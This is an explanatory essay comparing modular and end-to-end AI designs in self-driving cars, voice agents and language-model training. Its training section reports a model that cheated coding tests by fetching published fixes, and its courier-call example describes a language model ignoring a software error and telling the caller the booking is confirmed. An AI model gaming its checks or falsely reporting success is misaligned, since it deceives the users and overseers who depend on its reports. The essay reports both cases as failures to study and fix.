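Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also cite Waymo as proof that an engineered system can have low enough bias to drive safely. Waymo has since explained that it trains the parts of its system together. Its system is still good evidence for keeping some structure, but no longer for developing each part independently.

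### What Waymo trains together and what it keeps apart

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a model with three main parts. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and reacts quickly. A slower vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, interprets unusual scenes. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini, then trained it further on its own driving data. The encoder and the vision-language model both feed into the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car.

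The sensor fusion encoder describes the scene using both structured objects, which people can read, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. For the woman behind the van, the objects might include "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, stationary", while the embedding might also reflect the angle of her head. According to Understanding AI, Waymo probably uses something like the method in one of its 2024 papers, which gave each object an embedding.

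The decoder can therefore use details that no programmer thought to include, and engineers can still inspect a list of objects. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for driving well.

During training, the error signal runs backwards through the whole model. If the decoder chooses a worse trajectory than the one in the training example, training adjusts the decoder and then both parts that feed it. This is how the sensor fusion encoder learns which details help with driving. Unlike the line of address text at the depot, an embedding lets the error signal through, because small changes in its numbers cause small changes in the output.

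The structured objects keep their meaning because engineers can compare them with what was in the scene. If the encoder leaves out a pedestrian, that is an error regardless of what the car does next. Waymo's system is therefore fully hybrid, because engineers can both read its interface and check whether the contents are correct.

Speed is one reason for having two encoders. A model that reasons in words can take a long and unpredictable time to respond, and at 30 mph the car covers 1.3 metres every tenth of a second. The sensor fusion encoder handles cases such as a person appearing from behind a parked vehicle. The vision-language model handles scenes such as a burning car, where the lane may be physically clear but the sensible choice is to turn around. Both full-size models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

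A separate validation layer then checks every trajectory the model proposes. According to Waymo's August 2026 post, this layer also uses AI and tests each trajectory against firm physical limits and traffic laws. If the model proposed passing the van at 30 mph, the layer might calculate that the car could not stop in time if the woman stepped out, and reject the trajectory.

How much protection this gives depends on where the validation layer gets its information. The December post says that the structured objects make onboard validation possible, and that the decoder also produces signals for it. If the encoder misses the woman and the validation layer relies on the encoder's objects, the layer will miss her too. Such shared failures also limited the sample-complexity argument. A separate check works better when the car has detected a pedestrian but makes a bad decision about her.

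### Waymo's case against pure end-to-end systems

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in August 2026 that a purely end-to-end system could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He pointed out that even the largest models still make things up, and that a car cannot undo a mistake and try again. In his post that week, he called the validation layer non-negotiable.

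Waymo says it has tried such systems. In 2024 it published EMMA, a research model built on Gemini that turned camera images directly into trajectories. Waymo found that EMMA was weak at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power to run. Dolgov told Understanding AI that a design like this makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

This testimony comes from the company with the most experience, but Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants everyone to meet would also protect its long head start. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* (2026) reported that Waymo used the same post to dismiss Tesla's strategy of gradually turning driver assistance into full autonomy as a "false summit", without naming the company.

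In the statement, Waymo rejects a system with no readable interface and no separate check, but it doesn't reject joint training. The August post recommends fewer, larger models so that data can determine what is relevant instead of "brittle human priors". Dragomir Anguelov, who leads research at Waymo, has said that end-to-end describes how developers train a system, not how many parts it has. He favoured a few large components but saw no consensus on whether there should be only one.

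### GM's middle path and Nvidia's second driver

GM's design, which Agarwal described in *Compound AI* (March 2026), is close to Waymo's. Shared encoders combine the sensor readings, and a perception decoder turns the result into readable maps and tracks of moving objects. The trajectory generator receives both these outputs and the encoders' embeddings. Guardrails then check that the trajectory is within physical limits, stays in drivable space and keeps safety margins. In training, error signals from the trajectory run back into the shared encoders, and GM can use the readable outputs to penalise a simulated collision or a crossed boundary.

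Pratik Agarwal, who directs GM's work on onboard autonomy, considered the simpler option of putting guardrails around a single end-to-end network. He thought this would make the network safer, but engineers still couldn't see why it had proposed a bad trajectory, and it would need just as much data. GM plans to build one system with every capability and base all its products on it, from basic driver assistance to self-driving cars.

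A self-driving system built from separate parts can still be hard to interpret. The car supplier Bosch has separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning, but trains them together, so the interfaces between them can change. Yoshida reported that when someone at a conference asked how easily people could interpret those interfaces, Bosch's chief technology officer had no clear answer.

The chip maker Nvidia separates the two approaches more sharply. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the company's driving software as two complete stacks running side by side: a learned end-to-end driver and a conventional stack whose decisions engineers can trace. The learned driver controls the car when an evaluator rates this as safe, and the conventional stack controls it otherwise.

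Waymo and GM check a trajectory, while Nvidia has a second, conventional driver ready to supply a different one, which helps when the learned driver has no good plan. But Nvidia has to maintain two stacks, and the car is only as capable as the conventional driver whenever the evaluator selects it. The evaluator also has to detect that something is wrong. If the learned driver is wrongly confident that nobody is behind the van, the evaluator may leave it in control, just as the depot's large model never received the labels that the small model confidently misread.

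These companies have moved away from training components separately more than from having engineers decide how to combine them. Engineers at Waymo and GM no longer decide everything about a pedestrian that gets passed to the planner, but they still require the system to list pedestrians and include a separate check that can override the learned driving model.

### Driverless miles and crashes

Waymo has by far the larger record of the two companies whose results can be set side by side. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, Waymo reports on its safety page. The page compares crashes per million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

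| Outcome | Waymo | Human estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries over the miles Waymo's cars drove, and Waymo had about three. The company does the analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes a list so that others can repeat the work. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure because many crashes go unreported. It acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists.

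An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers in three of the cities but higher in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

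The human estimates on Waymo's page exclude freeways, where its cars had serious trouble in 2026. On 5 November three of them drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported that the state banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said nobody was hurt and restricted freeway driving elsewhere too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures and had made corrections before the November incidents.

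Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles over their handling of closed lanes and, separately, over a crash in May that resembles the van example. A police officer signalled one of its cars to stop at a junction, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A validation layer cannot enforce an instruction that the rest of the system has not retained, or keep a car out of a lane that nothing has marked as closed.

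Tesla's driverless record is much shorter but growing fast. In July, the company claimed 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By October, it claimed more than 3.11 million driverless miles since January with no injuries, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*.

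Tesla's record of no injury crashes in 3.11 million miles is a good start, but the distance is too short to show that Tesla matches Waymo. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a company would expect about two over that distance, and would have none about one time in eight. Tesla's record shows with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about 0.96 per million miles. That is well below the human estimate of 3.25 for Austin, where Tesla runs its driverless service, but the human figure includes faster roads than Tesla's cars normally use. The record provides almost no evidence about serious injuries, since human drivers in Austin would also have a better than even chance of causing none over the same distance.

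Tesla's total of 3.11 million miles leaves out miles driven with a safety monitor in the car. The federal file of crashes involving its robotaxis held 43 reports, but some of those crashes happened with a monitor on board, so dividing 43 by 3.11 million miles would give a misleading rate. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. Tesla also tests its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, with human drivers in Austin and elsewhere. Federal files record two injury crashes and a collision at 53 mph involving those cars in September.

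Tesla withholds its written descriptions of crashes as confidential business information (Fortune, February 2026), so outsiders cannot tell which crashes its software could have avoided. Mobileye's and GM's accounts of their designs give no driverless mileage or crash rates, so the available results do not yet test those designs.

### Why the results do not compare designs

Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps as well as cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. If Waymo has fewer crashes per mile, that may be mostly because its lidar can detect objects in the dark, rather than because of its validation layer. Waymo found that its models' perception was much better with cameras, lidar and radar than with any of the three missing. The companies also drive on different streets at different speeds, and they use different criteria to decide when a car still needs a person in it.

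Even Waymo's own total mixes designs, because the company moved gradually from many small models to a few large ones while it drove those miles. The insurance institute's data ends in 2024, a year before Waymo described its current model. Koopman argued that a robotaxi with end-to-end software is "a completely different vehicle", and that it is suspect to claim its predecessor's safety record for it. Outsiders cannot tell when such a change happens. Before Waymo's December post, the robotics professor Missy Cummings saw videos of its cars turning into oncoming traffic and guessed that the company had quietly started using end-to-end learning, but she had no way to check.

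A fair comparison would have to change only the design. One company would fit identical cars with the same sensors and maps, and train each design on the same driving data with the same amount of computing power. It could then compare separately trained parts, a jointly trained model with readable objects, and a single network, each with and without a validation layer. It would assign trips to cars at random and apply the same rules for when a person could step in.

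Such a trial would need a great many miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two crash rates, a and b, at the usual 5% significance level, each design has to drive roughly:

miles = 7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

If one design had Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 per million miles and another had half that, telling the two apart would take about 70 million miles of driving by each. Telling a serious-injury rate of 0.01 per million miles from one of 0.02 would take more than two billion miles by each.

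Developers would have to do most of the testing in simulation, where they can run every design through the same scene, with the same woman behind the same van, thousands of times. The simulated traffic has to react to the car, because a recorded pedestrian will keep walking whatever the car does. The testers should also avoid building the simulator and the scoring system from the model under test. Waymo's driver, simulator and critic (the system that grades its driving) all come from the same foundation model, so the simulator could rarely produce the situations that the driver misinterprets, or the critic could fail to penalize the driver's mistakes in them.

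The trial should also repeat the training with different amounts of data. If Mobileye is right about variance, the divided systems will perform better when data is limited. If Wayve and Tesla are right about scale, the single network will catch up as data grows, and the results will give some idea of how much data it needs.

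## Speech recognition and voice agents

Developers of speech recognition systems used to train the parts separately and combine them by hand. They switched to a single jointly trained network when it did the job better, a change that driving companies still argue about. That network then became one component of a new pipeline, in which a recogniser turns a caller's speech into text, a language model decides what to do, and a speech synthesiser reads out the reply. Companies now also sell models that take in speech and produce speech directly, though one of the newest brings back part of the pipeline by passing its harder work to a text model.

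### From three models to one

For decades, most speech recognisers combined three parts. An acoustic model scored how well each short slice of sound matched the basic sounds of the language. A pronunciation dictionary, compiled largely by hand, listed the sounds in each word. A language model, much simpler than today's, estimated how likely a sequence of words was. For audio A, the recogniser chose the words W with the highest score:

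score = log P(A | W) + λ × log P(W)

The acoustic model and dictionary supplied the first term, and the language model supplied the second. Engineers tuned the combination weight, λ, by trying values on test recordings. Suppose a caller says "Mill Road" on a crackly line. The acoustic term is −10.2 for "Mill Road" and −10.0 for "Hill Road". The language model's training data includes more deliveries to Mill Road, so its scores are −3.0 for "Mill Road" and −3.5 for "Hill Road". With λ at 1, the recogniser correctly picks "Mill Road", which totals −13.2 against −13.5, but with λ at 0.2 it picks "Hill Road".

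An end-to-end recogniser learns sounds, spellings and likely word sequences together, from recordings paired with transcripts. Early versions made more errors than the systems they were meant to replace. In *Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015), Chan and colleagues reported that one had a word error rate of 14.1% on Google voice searches. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Adding a separate language model cut it to 10.3%, but Google's conventional system had a rate of 8.0%.

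Just over two years later, in December 2017, *State-of-the-Art Speech Recognition with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, by Chiu, Sainath and colleagues at Google, reported a network that had overtaken the best conventional system. Trained on 12,500 hours of speech, the network had an error rate of 5.6% on voice searches, against 6.7% for the conventional system, and 4.1% against 5.0% on dictation. The researchers kept one part of the older design, a separate language model, but in the smaller role of re-ranking the network's candidate transcripts.

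As Shah predicted, the structured system arrived first and the end-to-end system later overtook it. Conditions for this were unusually favourable, because the transcript was both the final goal and the training label, transcribed recordings were plentiful, and anyone could count the errors. A recogniser can also get a word wrong thousands of times during development without hurting anyone, whereas a self-driving car's mistakes can injure people.

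### A call to a courier company

Callers usually want a voice agent to act on what they say, not just transcribe it. The models that were best at interpreting requests and operating software had learned mainly from text, so the quickest way to let people talk to them was to put a speech recogniser in front and a speech synthesiser behind. The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models in this way, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

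Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MTVA-Bench*, describe a call that goes wrong in such a pipeline. A customer phones a courier company to move a delivery. Suppose the parcel number is 48213 and the agent offers Friday. The customer says "Friday", pauses for two seconds, and adds "yeah, okay" in a flat voice. The call might then go like this:

1. A detector that listens for silence takes the pause for the end of the customer's turn, so it passes on "Friday" as a complete message.
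2. The recogniser turns the speech into text. Earlier in the call, it wrote the parcel number as 48218.
3. The language model reads "Friday" as agreement. It picks the right function in the company's software, one that reschedules deliveries, and fills in the wrong number. The software returns an error.
4. The language model ignores the error and writes that everything is confirmed. The synthesiser reads this out exactly as written.

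The recogniser caused only one of these mistakes. The language model could have read the number back, waited for a clear answer and reported the error. Mishra and colleagues, who work at the voice company Smallest AI, tested seven language models on 490 simulated calls, using text that sometimes contained recognition errors. Six of the models scored within 6.4 points of each other on choosing the right function, but their overall scores differed by up to 24.4 points. They differed more in the values they filled in, the order of their actions and what they told the caller than in the functions they chose.

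The transcript leaves out the customer's pause and flat voice, which a human clerk might have noticed and responded to by offering Saturday. A customer who was delighted with Friday could just as well have said "Friday yeah okay".

In return, keeping the parts separate lets an engineer see from the transcript that the recogniser turned the 3 into an 8, and lets the company switch to a stronger language model the week it comes out. The company can also intervene during the call. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes software that removes card numbers and patients' names from the transcript before the language model receives it. Some companies also keep a separate synthesiser so they can fix the pronunciation of drug names.

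### Models that work directly on speech

A speech-to-speech model uses an encoder to turn sound into lists of numbers, much like the embeddings in Waymo's system, and produces audio in reply. No later part has to depend on a transcript, so the model could use the customer's pause and answer in a gentler tone. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked within a single model, which made it faster than the three-model chain. But it still waited for silence before it answered, so it could interrupt a speaker who paused briefly. Newer models are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time.

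A model that receives the sound of a voice may still not make much use of it. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, measures what there is to gain by the information about the right answer that the audio carries and the transcript lacks:

acoustic surplus = I(audio; answer) − I(transcript; answer)

Audio adds almost nothing to the transcript when a caller asks for the capital of France, but it adds more when the question is whether the customer is happy with Friday. Billa hypothesizes that when the audio adds almost nothing, a speech model should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, as a pipeline that transcribes the speech and passes the text to the same language model.

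### Why the language model has to match

Several studies have compared the two designs, and the early results seemed to favour pipelines. Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceAgentBench*, published in October 2025, used more than 6,000 spoken requests in English and six Indian languages, all in synthetic speech. The systems had to choose software functions and fill in their details, such as a destination for a cab. The pipelines used the recogniser Whisper followed by one of three language models. The table shows the percentage of English requests for which a system filled in the details correctly, for the best speech model and two of the pipelines:

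| Task | KimiAudio (7 billion parameters) | Whisper + Qwen3 (8 billion) | Whisper + Llama 3.3 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function, already chosen | 75.8 | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| One function, chosen from a list | 70.5 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Several independent functions | 75.2 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Functions that depend on each other | 5.0 | 14.8 | 10.0 |
| Conversation over several turns | 61.4 | 36.8 | 61.6 |
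| Average | 57.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 |

Jain and colleagues concluded that pipelines did better. A pipeline did have the best average, but its language model was ten times the size of the speech model. KimiAudio averaged slightly higher than the pipeline of similar size, but only because of the conversations, without which it would trail by 56.6 to 61.1. They also point out that developers had trained the text models to use software, but had trained most speech models mainly to understand audio.

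The pipelines had a clearer lead in the Indian languages, where the similar-sized pipeline averaged 35.4% and KimiAudio 28.2%. They also benefited from having replaceable parts. Whisper made many errors in these languages, and replacing it with a recogniser built for them recovered roughly 40–55% of the accuracy lost to transcription in most of them.

When a pipeline and a speech model use different language models, their scores are hard to compare. Suppose the pipeline scores 60 and the speech model scores 50. The ten-point difference could come from the transcript or from a better language model. A tester can check by putting the speech model's own language model into the pipeline. If the pipeline's score then drops to 50, the transcript made no difference.

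Billa did this for three speech models with published parameters, pairing Whisper with the language model inside each. Two systems can have the same score while getting different questions right, so the study also compared their answers one by one, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures how much two systems agree beyond chance. If they agree on 90% of yes/no questions and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. On common-sense questions, κ between the speech model Ultravox and a pipeline with a different language model was 0.65. It rose to 0.78 when the pipeline used the same language model as Ultravox, so part of the apparent difference between the two designs came from their language models.

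Ultravox and its matched pipeline agreed closely when sorting news stories by topic (κ = 0.93). When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, and the transcription was correct in 81% of their shared errors. Qwen2-Audio behaved less like its matched pipeline, with κ between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that needed only the words, so the degree of equivalence varies between models.

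Billa also removed the parts of Ultravox's and Qwen2-Audio's internal signals that predicted the text, which reduced accuracy to almost zero on every task. Removing the same number of random directions from Ultravox's signals lowered its accuracy on news topics only from 82.9% to 78.9%. Both models apparently produce something like a transcript internally and depend on it. They also retain information about pitch and loudness but make little use of it. On recognising emotions in dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, the three open speech models scored between 30% and 44%, while a pipeline that received only the words scored 52%. That pipeline had a newer language model, which may explain some of the gap. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash tied with the pipeline on emotion and beat it on sarcasm, by 68% to 60%, so some speech models may already use some information from the voice.

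Noise hurt the pipelines less than the speech models. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, Billa's strongest pipeline lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points on tasks that could be done from the words alone. The speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on two of those tasks. Billa attributes the pipeline's smaller losses to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied audio. A speech model could train on such audio too, so the advantage may be temporary.

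Billa's speech models were small or are now old. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Text to Voice*, a study published in May by the business phone company Dialpad, used newer ones. They took 313 written requests that required a software function and converted them to synthetic speech. Each model received the correct text, the speech itself, or a transcript from a separate recogniser, apparently with the same model used throughout each row:

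| Model | Correct text | Speech directly | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

The two spoken conditions differ by at most 1.5 points, and which one scores higher varies. Gemini's 0.9-point difference is about three requests out of 313. Speech-to-speech models also make the courier pipeline's mistake. When a model succeeded with text but failed with speech, the most common cause was a wrong value, such as a misheard number, which accounted for 57% of Gemini's failures. Another 26% to 37% of failures, depending on the model, came from bad decisions about whether to use a function, so better speech recognition alone would not eliminate the gap between text and speech.

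Transcription can reduce a language model's accuracy much more when the audio is harder. *Audio2Tool* (Pahwa, Beedu and colleagues, 2026) used commands for cars, homes and wearable devices, with varied accents and background noise. On commands containing several requests, one language model chose the right functions 61% of the time from the correct text but only 48% of the time from Whisper's transcripts.

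A test with matched models isolates the effect of the design, but a company choosing a voice agent does not have to use matched models. In Laskar and colleagues' study, the text model Qwen3-32B scored 70.7 on the correct text. If transcription lowered its score by 3.3 points, as it did for Qwen3-Omni, a pipeline built on Qwen3-32B would score about 67, well above the 60.4 that Qwen3-Omni scored from speech. The two designs perform about equally when their language models are equal, and the pipeline's main advantage is that its owner can choose a better language model.

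### A pipeline with two general models

Text models also have the advantage of more time to reason, because a caller will not wait in silence for half a minute while a model does so. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents on 278 tasks such as changing a flight. GPT-5 solved 85% of them in text, with as much time to reason as it needed. Three commercial speech-to-speech agents solved 31–51% over a clean phone line, and 26–38% with noise, interruptions and varied accents. The models were not matched, so the gap does not isolate the effect of speech. Ray and colleagues note that under ideal conditions the voice agents had nearly caught up with text models that answer without reasoning first.

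Voice agents that complete tasks accurately tend to be less pleasant to talk to. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* covers 20 pipelines and systems that work directly on audio. None did well on both task accuracy and the experience of the conversation, according to *DuplexWorld* (2026).

OpenAI divides the work of a voice assistant between two models. GPT-Live, released in ChatGPT in July 2026, handles the conversation and can decide many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt. When a question needs a web search or careful reasoning, it passes the work to a text model and keeps talking until the result arrives. OpenAI opened this arrangement to other developers in September 2026 (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). They choose the text model, which can come from another company, and write the code that connects it.

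OpenAI presents GPT-Live as a way to avoid the brittle handoffs of the old chain. It removes two of them, since one model now listens and speaks, but the remaining handoff looks like the old ones. In OpenAI's sample code, the application sends the conversation's context to a coding agent as text, asks for two short sentences and passes the written answer back. If the courier used this design, the voice model could respond to the customer's pause itself, but the model that reschedules the parcel would receive information about the pause only if it had been put into words.

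The old pipeline used a recogniser with a narrow objective, whereas the new one combines two broad models, GPT-Live and the text model behind it. People still choose and connect the models, but GPT-Live determines during the call when to hand work over. GPT-Live also supplies transcripts, which help with later inspection. They offer less control than the old transcript did because they are made alongside the conversation, and editing them with software does not change the audio that GPT-Live has already processed.

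The newest independent scores for commercial speech-to-speech models come from Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, a Chinese-language edition of its leaderboard. In late November 2026 it included these results:

| Model | Customer-service tasks solved | Live conversations with the right final action | Seconds before the reply begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (High) | 79.9% | 92.3% | 0.61 |
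| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% | 87.4% | 1.34 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 68.6% | 89.1% | 1.35 |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 90.9% | 1.24 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 High | 45.7% | 91.5% | 1.21 |

The customer-service test is a newer version of Ray and colleagues' benchmark. GPT-Realtime-1.5, which they tested in March, solves 38.8% of the tasks in this version, so the best score has roughly doubled within a year. The two GPT-Live rows use the same voice model. Replacing Sol at low reasoning effort with Astra at medium effort raised the share of tasks solved by 15 percentage points. It did not help in the live conversations, which involve jobs such as booking a dental appointment.

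Phonic 1 has the highest score without a separately named text model, so delegation may not be necessary for good results. The comparison is not exact, because GPT-Live ran with extra instructions and a different set-up for the simulated caller. The leaderboard also leaves out traditional pipelines, so it does not show whether speech-to-speech models have overtaken the best of them. Every model in the table took more than 600 milliseconds to reply, whereas VentureBeat gives 200–300 for speech-to-speech models and more than 500 for ordinary pipelines. Artificial Analysis timed replies to reasoning questions, which probably take longer than small talk.

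### What companies have deployed

The claim that most voice agents in use are still pipelines rests on statements by Mishra and colleagues, Sharma (in *Are Speech-to-Speech Models Ready to Replace Cascade Models?*) and Future AGI. All three statements come from people at companies that sell products to voice-agent developers, and none is an independent count. Sharma's is slightly more persuasive because the article grew out of a conversation with a co-founder of Ultravox, which sells the rival design.

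VentureBeat is the best source that doesn't sell a product in this market, but it gives no market shares and takes many of its figures from vendors. According to VentureBeat, speech-to-speech models suit large volumes of routine, low-risk calls, while pipelines suit healthcare and finance, where companies have to show what the system received and did. This is plausible, because the transcript is most valuable to a company that may have to explain a call to a regulator.

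Some businesses are dropping the old design. OpenAI quotes a customer that replaced its pipeline with GPT-Live and removed 23,000 lines of code, and Yelp reports better call handling after a similar change. OpenAI chose which customers to quote, so these examples don't show how many others tried the model and kept their pipelines.

The answer may also depend on whether one counts agents or conversations. One consumer product could account for more spoken conversations than thousands of business phone agents, so most conversations could go through something other than a pipeline even if most agents are pipelines. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, and GPT-Live is now the default for Voice. However, the figure includes Dictation, which needs only a recogniser, and OpenAI does not report the two separately.

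## How general-purpose language models are trained

Developers also use narrow objectives to train general-purpose language models, although these models look like the clearest exception to that practice. A single network can translate a letter, fix a program and plan a delivery round, but developers split its training by task, with separate data, practice environments and graders. Several now train a specialist model for each field and then merge the specialists into the model they release.

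### One objective for many tasks

Until the late 2010s, a company that wanted to translate letters, summarise them and pick out the complaints usually trained a separate model for each task, each on its own set of labelled examples. Next-word prediction made this unnecessary because almost any language task can be written as text to continue. A good continuation of "The box was soaked and three days late. The customer felt" is "angry", and predicting that word takes much the same skill as picking out complaints. If an English sentence is followed by "In French:", the text should continue with a translation. Training uses the same loss for both, and the correct answer is the next word in ordinary text, so nobody has to label it.

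A model trained only on this objective can do surprisingly well at other tasks. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi tested an early version of its model MiMo-V2-Flash, which it had trained only to predict text. Given eight solved examples before each problem, the model solved 92.3% of a standard set of school maths problems, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

General models are still displacing small specialised ones. Before a chatbot replies, the system has to decide whether to search the web, write the search queries and judge how authoritative the sources need to be. Developers usually gave these tasks to a separate small model, which had to process the whole conversation again. In 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek moved them into its main model, DeepSeek-V4. Engineers add a special marker to the conversation for each task, and the model reuses what it has already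 computed. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), users wait less time for the first word and engineers have one fewer model to maintain. Engineers still define each task and connect its result to the rest of the chatbot.

### Data, environments and graders

Developers begin by choosing a mixture of text. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash on 27 trillion tokens. The first 22 trillion came from a broad collection of web pages, books, papers and code. For the next 4 trillion, Xiaomi increased the share of code and added about 5% synthetic reasoning data, and for the last trillion it favoured long documents. The shares act as combination weights because the loss is an average over all the text, so doubling the share of code roughly doubles its influence on the parameters.

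In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. Engineers again choose the proportions of different kinds of examples. For its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025).

Reinforcement learning then requires tasks to practise on and a way to score the results. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi prepared about 120,000 coding tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 tasks with other tools. A coding task comes with its own copy of a software project, in which the model can edit files and run commands. Each kind of task also has its own grader. The examples below come from MiMo-V2-Flash, except for the last, which Xiaomi used for a later model:

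| Task | How the grader scores an attempt |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Programs and a language model check the answer against a known solution |
| Code | Automated tests run the program |
| Helpfulness and safety | A language model applies a written list of criteria |
| Web pages | A model watches a video of the page in use and scores its appearance and function |
| Reproducing a security flaw | A rule checks that the program crashes in the right way at the right place |

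Leaving something out of the rewards can have visible effects. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, mixed languages when it was not rewarded for keeping to one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) suggests this happened because the model's training text was mostly Chinese and English.

Goodhart's law also applies to these graders. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a later model, describes how the model sometimes passed coding tests without solving the problem. Asked to fix a fault in pytest, a program for testing software, the model installed a newer release and read the published fix. Xiaomi cut off network access, removed leftover files that revealed solutions, and had an AI agent search for other ways to cheat until it found none. In the final training run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts.

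AI agents also wrote many of the tasks and scoring criteria for that model, and DeepSeek trained V4 itself to grade attempts at tasks that are hard to verify. Engineers therefore hand over much of the detailed grading work to AI, but they still decide which fields to train models in and what counts as a good result in each.

### When two answers change places

A grader that scores several qualities also has to combine them. Suppose a customer asks a courier company's assistant how to claim for a broken vase. One answer is thorough and takes 600 words. The other takes 200 words but leaves out the deadline for claims. A grader gives them 0.9 and 0.7 for correctness, and scores brevity as 1 minus the number of words divided by 1,000. If m is the weight on correctness:

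reward = m × correctness + (1 − m) × brevity

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Reward if m = 0.8 | Reward if m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Short | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The two answers score equally when m is two-thirds. With m at 0.8, the assistant learns to mention the deadline, and with m at 0.5, it learns to leave it out. Engineers have to judge which is better for customers, as they do when setting the weights in a feed.

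On 1 December 2025, DeepSeek released two versions of its model DeepSeek-V3.2 that show a similar trade-off. It trained the Speciale version only on reasoning tasks and with a weaker penalty for long outputs. DeepSeek (2025) said that Speciale was stronger on complex tasks but used more tokens, and presented the ordinary version as the one for daily use. Speciale's results cannot be attributed to the weaker penalty alone, because the two versions also had different training data.

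Engineers can choose the formula as well as the weights. For some of its coding tasks, Xiaomi multiplies the scores:

reward = test result × quality of the solution × quality of the working method

The test result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose a clumsy program passes and scores 0.4 for the solution and 0.3 for the method, while an elegant one fails but scores 0.9 for each. Averaging the three scores would rank the elegant program higher, by 0.60 to 0.57. Multiplying them gives the elegant program 0 and the clumsy one 0.12. Xiaomi's length penalty likewise applies only to successful attempts, and only on tasks where enough attempts succeed, so the model has room to explore hard problems at length.

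### Specialists first, then one model

Developers could put all these tasks into a single training run, which is called joint or mixed reinforcement learning. They often train specialist models first, because improving a model in one field can make it worse in another. Xiaomi calls this the "see-saw" effect.

For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in six areas: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. Each started from the same base model and went through its own large-scale reinforcement learning. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model, a method called distillation. The resulting model performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and a round of joint reinforcement learning eliminated the difference.

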